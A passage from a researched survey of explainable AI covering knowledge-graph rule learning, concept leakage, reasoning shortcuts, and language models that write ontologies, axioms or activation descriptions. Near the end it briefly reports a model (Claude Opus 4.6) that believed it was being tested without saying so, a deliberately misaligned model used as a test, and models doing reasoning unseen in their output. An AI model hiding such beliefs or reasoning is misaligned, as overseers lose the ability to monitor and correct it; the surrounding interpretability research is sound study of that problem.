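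Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report that the approach improved both accuracy and explainability on these photographs. By explainability they largely mean agreement with the experts' graph. That is a reasonable aim for a classifier of architectural styles, because experts define the labels. In medicine, though, a contribution that contradicts the graph could be a mistake by the network or a gap in what the experts know.

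CLARK, by Khan, Gherardini and colleagues (2026), in *CLARK*, uses a knowledge graph that comes from the data instead. A program divides each column of a medical table into ranges and links values that tend to occur together, such as a large tumour radius and a malignant diagnosis. CLARK turns the links into rules with weights, where a link of strength p gets the weight

w = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

The probability of a possible patient is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules that the patient satisfies. A link of strength 0.8 gives its rule a weight of about 1.39, so a patient who satisfies that rule is four times as probable as one who breaks it but otherwise satisfies the same rules. CLARK repeatedly adds candidate rules, learns their weights, discards those whose weights are unstable when it resamples the patients, and updates the graph.

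To diagnose a patient, it scores the nodes of the finished graph by their direct links (degree) or by both direct and indirect links (PageRank). The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label.

| | Heart disease, PageRank | Heart disease, degree | Breast cancer, PageRank | Breast cancer, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 81.16% | 80.62% | 90.97% | 92.16% |
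| Change from learning weights | −3.83 | −4.81 | +1.49 | −1.19 |
| Change from weights and the best set of new rules | +1.22 | +0.55 | +1.19 | +0.40 |

Khan and colleagues give the overall improvement as 3.36, but this is the sum of the four changes in the last row, which average 0.84 points. The heart data cover only 303 patients, so even the largest gain amounts to about four people. Khan and colleagues did not compare CLARK with an opaque classifier, so the results don't show whether using rules worsens performance. It is also unclear whether a doctor could read the model, because the original graph for heart disease already gives 1,118 rules, and the two most useful rule learners raise this to 2,609 and 4,709.

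### Concepts that leak

A concept score between 0 and 1 can carry information beyond the concept's meaning, which a bottleneck is supposed to keep out. Suppose most of the severe knee cases come from a specialist clinic whose X-ray machine leaves a faint mark on its images. The network could learn to score bone spurs 0.95 in the clinic's images and 0.75 in everyone else's. A radiologist would read both scores as "spur present", but the second step can use the difference to identify where the X-ray came from. If she corrects a missed spur by entering 1, the second step may also treat the X-ray as one from the clinic.

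Researchers call this concept leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones in images that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct label for both concepts was therefore always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The second step still did clearly better than chance by using small differences in the concept scores.

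One result from Koh and colleagues is consistent with leakage, although they did not set out to study it. When they trained an X-ray model jointly and gave the concepts very little weight, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. That would be surprising if the second step used the concepts as their names suggest. Joint training also reduced the error on birds by about four percentage points while barely changing the accuracy of the concepts. Leakage could explain part of that gain, but the experiment can't confirm this.

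The simplest remedies are to round the scores to yes or no, or to train the second step on the true concepts so that it never learns to use the small differences. On the X-rays, the second remedy, called independent training, gave the best results once all ten concepts had been corrected, but without corrections it did slightly worse than the other training methods.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marton Havasi and colleagues (2022) try to remove the causes of leakage. Their network accounts for how concepts depend on each other when it predicts them as yes or no, and it has a separate channel for information that the listed concepts don't cover. They report accuracy close to that of models that leak, and much better results when people correct concepts. But as Koh and colleagues had pointed out, such a channel may also carry information about a concept that someone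 has just corrected.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Some systems learn concepts without any concept labels. The designer writes down the rule that connects concepts to decisions, and the network has to find concepts that make the rule give the right answers. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use the example of a self-driving car with this rule:

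pedestrian ∨ red light → stop

The car learns only from examples of when to stop. Suppose its network confuses the two concepts:

| In the road | What the network reports | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | yes |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop | yes |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | yes |
| Both | both | stop | yes |

Every decision is right, so training does not correct the network. This is called a reasoning shortcut. The explanations are wrong whenever only one of the two is present, and no test of the car's decisions can reveal the error.

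The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must stop for pedestrians. The network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance doesn't stop.

To get every decision right, the network must output "nothing" when the road is clear. In each of the other three situations, it can output "pedestrian", "red light" or both, and the car will still stop. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning concepts to situations lead to correct decisions, but only one gives the concepts their intended meaning.

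Also training the network on the ambulance's decisions removes most of the others. If there is only a red light, the car must stop and the ambulance must go, so the network has to report a red light and no pedestrian. If there is a pedestrian, with or without a red light, the network must report the pedestrian but may be right or wrong about the light. This leaves 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities, three of them wrong. Labelling the pedestrians in every training image would leave the same four, because the ambulance's decisions already show which images contain pedestrians. Only labels for the lights, or another task that depends on the lights, can remove the three errors.

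Changing the network's design can also help. If one detector received only the pedestrians in an image and another only the traffic lights, the original rule alone would exclude every wrong reading. But somebody would first have to separate the pedestrians from the lights in each image, which is most of what the network was supposed to learn.

Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies for shortcuts, including extra tasks, concept labels and making the network reconstruct its input from the concepts. They concluded that shortcuts are hard to deal with. In a 2024 follow-up, they called detailed concept labels the only trustworthy remedy, and an expensive one.

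The follow-up proposes BEARS, a method for warning users about shortcuts rather than preventing them. It trains several networks to make the right decisions while pushing them to use different concepts. In the driving example, some would detect a pedestrian where others detect a red light, so their average confidence in either would be low. Marconato and colleagues found that this made several existing systems less overconfident about ambiguous concepts without making their decisions less accurate. It also helped identify which concepts were most worth labelling by hand.

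## Language models as writers of ontologies and logical explanations, 2024 to 2026

Most of the methods described so far required manual preparation. Annotators marked the objects in thousands of photographs, and the Athens group corrected the links between 100 of them and WordNet by hand. Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly left this work to language models, which can describe a photograph in seconds in whatever words seem to fit. Some also use them to write the rules and axioms, or to translate finished rules into English. This saves most of the labour but introduces new errors, some of which are hard to notice in fluent text.

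### Terms supplied by a language model

A model that accepts sound or images can describe any new input without a person having to do it. Previously, to explain a patient's result in terms of symptoms, a hospital first needed a doctor to describe her cough. Such a model might also have mentioned the man on the forklift, whom the annotators of ADE20K overlooked.

The people who built explanation datasets followed conventions that a language model won't follow unless someone enforces them. They kept the classifier's labels out of the descriptions, but a language model describing a photograph of a macaw will naturally write "macaw". They also gave each term a fixed place in a hierarchy. A language model may write "parrot" for one photograph and "tropical bird" for the next, and without a hierarchy, a program treats the two terms as unrelated and splits the evidence between them.

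Language models can also name parts of a network, as GPT-4 did with hidden neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* does this on a much larger scale, inside language models themselves. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, in the hope that each number has a clearer meaning. There can be millions of these numbers, too many for people to name, so a language model describes each one and an automated pipeline scores the descriptions. The scoring is essential because a name can fit the original examples and still be wrong, like the label "paper towels" and "jar" for neuron 60.

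### How OCCAM works

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, let a language model propose the terms but use an experiment to decide which of them matter. OCCAM explains image classifiers by removing objects from photographs, and it only needs to see the classifier's output. It works in five steps:

1. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, lists the concepts it finds in a photograph.
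2. SAM 3, a program that finds the part of an image matching a phrase, marks the pixels that belong to each concept. OCCAM drops any concept for which it finds no region.
3. LaMa, a program that fills gaps in pictures, replaces the marked pixels with plausible background. It does this separately for each concept.
4. The classifier scores each edited picture.
5. OCCAM stores the results in a knowledge graph.

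If x is the photograph, k a concept and f the classifier's score for the label it originally chose, then

contribution(k) = f(x) − f(x without k)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a wolf behind a fence a score of 0.90 for "zoo".

| Removed object | New score | Contribution | Drop as a share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Fence | 0.12 | 0.78 | 87% |
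| Tree | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0% |

In the last column, any rise in the score counts as zero. The table shows which classifier responds to fences, and a rule about wild animals would have described that classifier incorrectly.

The knowledge graph has entries for labels, images, concepts and pieces of evidence. In simplified form, the result for the fence would be:

- photo 3, predicted as, zoo
- evidence 17, concerns image, photo 3
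- evidence 17, concerns concept, fence
- evidence 17, contribution, 0.78

A query can then average each concept's contribution over all photographs with a given label, and a language model turns the averages into a written report.

OCCAM's graph mainly records experiments, whereas SUMO and WordNet describe the world. Russo and colleagues expect dependencies between concepts to emerge from the averages rather than entering them in the graph. They use HermiT, a reasoner for OWL, to check that the graph is consistent, for example that each piece of evidence belongs to an image and a concept. This check cannot detect whether SAM 3 marked the wrong object in a photograph.

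### What removing an object can establish

The main objection to rules from annotated data was that their terms may only correlate with what the classifier uses. OCCAM's experiment partly answers this objection by removing the fence while leaving the wolf in place. The surfboard rule was never tested this way. This is also a better test than the knowledge-graph counterfactuals, which compare two different photographs.

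But the experiment tests a region of the image, and the region's name still comes from a language model. In an example from Russo and colleagues that uses volleyball photographs, "youth" was one of the three most influential concepts for a classifier called SigLIP. The program can't remove youth itself, so it removes whatever region SAM 3 matched to the word, presumably a young player. If the score falls, the player mattered, but the classifier may have responded to the player's arms, shirt or position at the net.

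The size of the region also affects the drop. In the published example for the label "macaw", the concepts with the largest average drops include "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw", while "beak" and "eye" have small ones. According to the generated report, the classifier relies mostly on these high-level categories rather than on the shape of the beak or eye. A simpler explanation is that the region for "parrot" covers the whole bird, so removing it leaves no macaw for any classifier to find. Concepts that nearly repeat the label will therefore tend to have the largest drops, whatever the classifier relies on.

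This also makes the main results hard to interpret. Russo and colleagues tested three classifiers on 15,380 photographs each. With OCCAM, removing the most influential concept in a photograph reduced the classifier's confidence by 94 to 96 per cent on average, compared with 84 to 88 per cent for CE-FAM, a method that needs access to the network's inner layers. The comparison excluded only regions covering at least 99 per cent of the image, so part of the difference could arise because OCCAM removes larger objects. The main results also don't include a comparison with removing another region of the same size. In a later experiment, the researchers corrected for size when they ranked concepts. Removing one influential concept from each image then reduced the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 69 to 23 per cent.

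Edited pictures could also confuse a classifier because they look unnatural. Russo and colleagues compared the original and edited images as whole collections, using a standard statistical measure, and found little difference. This makes widespread damage unlikely, but it doesn't rule out odd patches in individual pictures. Even a perfect edit has to fill the space left by a removed object, so a photograph with its fence removed may also have more grass.

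Removing one object at a time can also miss causes. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zoo" if it shows a fence or a cage, and one photograph shows both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the label, so both get a contribution of zero. The simple procedure in LIME's experiments that deleted one word after another had a similar problem. OCCAM also cannot test a property that has no region of its own, such as dusk or a sepia tone, or an object that Gemma 3 does not mention.

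### Reports with and without the ontology

Russo and colleagues also tested whether the ontology improves the written reports. A language model received the same results as plain text, as a JSON file, or through the ontology, which it could query. Four language models and 30 workers on Mechanical Turk then rated the reports from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Ontology | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.70 | 4.55 | 4.33 |
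| ChatGPT 5.2 | 4.80 | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Gemini 3 | 4.80 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Qwen 235B | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Average | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.23 |

Every judge rated the reports based on the ontology higher, but the reports covered only five labels. If each language model rated each report once, Gemma's difference of 0.20 comes from one extra point on one report. People's ratings of the ontology and plain-text reports differed by 0.15, and Russo and colleagues do not present these ratings as a formal user study.

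The judges rated how well each report fitted a set of images, but a report can fit the images and still be wrong about the classifier, as with the rule about wild animals. A more direct test would ask people to predict, from the reports, what the classifier does when an object is removed from an image. Their predictions could be checked against results that OCCAM already has.

### Asking a language model for axioms

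A language model that accepts images can also be the classifier, and can be asked to explain its label in logic. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, with four models and four sets of images of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. In each run, a model saw one or five labelled examples for each of two to four labels, then classified one new image per label. The 2,080 runs produced 5,760 decisions.

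The researchers compared five forms of explanation:

- no explanation, only the label;
- a short explanation in plain language;
- a list of the visible features that support the label;
- the features, followed by if-then rules for all the labels and a statement of which rule applies;
- description-logic axioms for the labels (a TBox), facts about the new image (an ABox), and the axioms that those facts satisfy.

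For a sunflower, the last form might be a rule that an image shows a sunflower if and only if it shows yellow petals and a dark centre, plus a statement that this image shows both.

| Form of explanation | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Plain language | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
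| Features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Axioms | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

Average accuracy fell with each more formal kind of explanation, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that deciding and explaining together is harder than deciding alone. But most of the fall comes from one small model. In 1,152 decisions, the four models made 42 more errors with axioms than with no explanation, and Qwen3 VL 8B made 35 of those. Without that model, accuracy falls by only about 0.8 percentage points. LLaMA 4 Scout was slightly more accurate with axioms than without, mainly because it did better on textures. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than these four, so the drop in accuracy may well be smaller for them.

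Another language model, a small version of GPT-5, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The scores on five of them are enough to show the pattern.

| Quality | Plain language | Features | If-then rules | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 | 3.97 |
| Logical coherence | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 |
| Specific details | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
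| Features that separate the label from the alternatives | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 |
| No invented features | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 |

The most logical format got the lowest score for logical coherence. If-then rules did much better. They were almost as comprehensible as plain language, and they were the best format for specific details and for features that distinguish the label.

The prompt may partly explain the poor axioms. It specifies OWL 2 but defines ⊑ to mean that images with a label "tend to have" a feature, whereas ⊑ in description logic allows no exceptions. The template also uses "hasVisualFeature([F1])" instead of the standard ∃hasVisualFeature.F1, so a reasoner would probably reject axioms that follow it exactly. If a model copied the placeholder F1, its axiom would name no visible feature. That could explain why Qwen's axioms scored only 1.06 for covering what the image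 shows and 1.09 for specific details, close to the minimum of 1.

Three researchers checked the automatic scores on a sample of 192 explanations, with two rating each one. Their rankings correlated with the model's at 0.73 for comprehensibility and 0.62 for coherence, but only 0.38 for invented features, so the last row of the table is less certain. Nobody outside the research team rated the explanations, and researchers are not typical readers. People taking courses on OWL, for example, often misread its axioms.

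The scores don't measure faithfulness either, because the judge compared each explanation with the image, not with what the model had used to choose the label. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues mention that a model can identify a flower correctly while giving the wrong number of petals. Explanations with more distinguishing features tended to accompany correct labels, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 for the first three formats and 0.21 for axioms. This would be expected if the models used those features, but easy images could also lead to both a correct label and a good description.

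### Turning rules into English

Another approach keeps the logic and uses a language model only to translate it into plain language. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) translate Horn rules that the program AMIE found in knowledge graphs. The rules describe patterns in the graph, not a classifier's behaviour, but they have the same form as explanation rules. One rule links accommodation of the type "Luxury Resort" to the price range "High end". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translated it as "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range."

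Freebase, a large knowledge graph, names its relations in a way that makes many rules harder to read. A name such as "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team" gives a domain, a type and a label, and some relations join two such names. In early tests, the language model often misunderstood what kind of thing a variable stood for, so Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li added each variable's type to the prompt, and then also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Three annotators rated the translations of 100 rules on a scale from 1 to 5. "Correctness" means the translation includes every part of the rule with the right logical connections.

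| Model and prompt | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rule without types | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types and reasoning steps | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini, with types and reasoning steps | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with types and reasoning steps | 4.67 | 4.70 |

The improvement from adding types shows, on a small scale, what an ontology can contribute, since the types come from the knowledge graph. When Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li removed the types and had a language model infer them from three examples of each rule, correctness was still 4.53. However, the inferred types were sometimes too narrow. All three examples of one rule came from tennis, so the model labeled a variable as a tennis player, although the rule applied to professional athletes in general. The terms ReEx uses can instead be too general.

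The annotators all had experience with logic and had been trained in the graphs' naming schemes, so their clarity ratings don't show how well other people would understand the sentences. Gemini 2.0 Flash also rated the translations for correctness, and its ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.69. The researchers used these ratings to select examples for training Zephyr, a smaller open model. After training, Zephyr's translations of biomedical rules matched the reference translations much more closely, but Gemini had written most of the references, so the improvement mainly shows that Zephyr had learned to write like Gemini.

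A correct translation can still mislead, because an English sentence easily hides how reliable a rule is. AMIE measures this as

confidence = (cases where body and head both hold) ÷ (cases where the body holds)

and Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li kept rules with a confidence of 0.1 or more. One of their rules states that a rocket engine that uses hydrogen peroxide as its oxidiser comes from the manufacturer NPO Energomash. Suppose a graph lists 200 such engines, and the company made 20 of them. The rule just reaches the threshold. "Engines that use hydrogen peroxide are made by NPO Energomash" would translate it correctly and be false of 180 engines. Including the confidence in the sentence would avoid this.

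### Text read from internal activity

Other researchers use language models to describe a network's internal activity in ordinary sentences, without an ontology or rules. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training data pair activations with questions and answers, which the researchers generate automatically because no list of what activations mean exists.

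Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such pairs. They start with two copies of the language model they want to explain. The first turns an activation into text, and the second has only the text and tries to rebuild the activation:

activation → text → rebuilt activation

Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, nobody can directly check whether an explanation is accurate, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The researchers therefore count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

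Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the words may not carry it in their ordinary sense. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which the choice between "large" and "big" stands for something unrelated to size. Concept leakage in bottleneck models is a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their training does not explicitly reward text that is faithful or easy to interpret.

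The researchers still found the text useful. In their tests on three versions of Anthropic's Claude, the explanations became more informative during training. When Claude Opus 4.6 was checked before its release, the explanations pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. In a separate test, automated agents with access to such explanations were better than those without at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

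Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards work of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) writes that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

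### Statements a program can check

A program can test a logical rule in ways that it can't test most sentences. If the rule is that every photograph with a fence gets the label "zoo", a program can search photographs with descriptions for one that has a fence and a different label, and a single case refutes the rule. It is much less clear what would refute "the classifier seems to associate enclosures with zoos". A reasoner can also combine the rule with other statements and report a contradiction, for example if another rule gives the same photographs the label "farm".

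None of this helps unless someone runs the right check. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues did not pass the axioms to a reasoner. A reasoner would only have checked whether they were well formed and consistent, and a consistent set of axioms can be completely wrong about a classifier. Testing the rule about fences also requires a way to decide which photographs show a fence. If a language model does this, its mistakes can create false exceptions to the rule or hide real ones.

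Free text has an advantage over an ontology when nobody has defined the terms an explanation needs. An ontology of objects in photographs has no term for a model's belief that someone is testing it, and its writers may not think to add one. Free text can also describe a tendency or an unusual combination without new definitions, and most people can read it without training.

A language model could suggest, from its own description of a few photographs, that fences matter to the classifier. A program could then turn this suggestion into a rule, count the exceptions and paint the fences out of some photographs. The person who asked about the label would get the rule in English, along with the number of exceptions. OCCAM edits images and Rule2Text translates rules into English, but neither tests a general rule about a classifier in this way.
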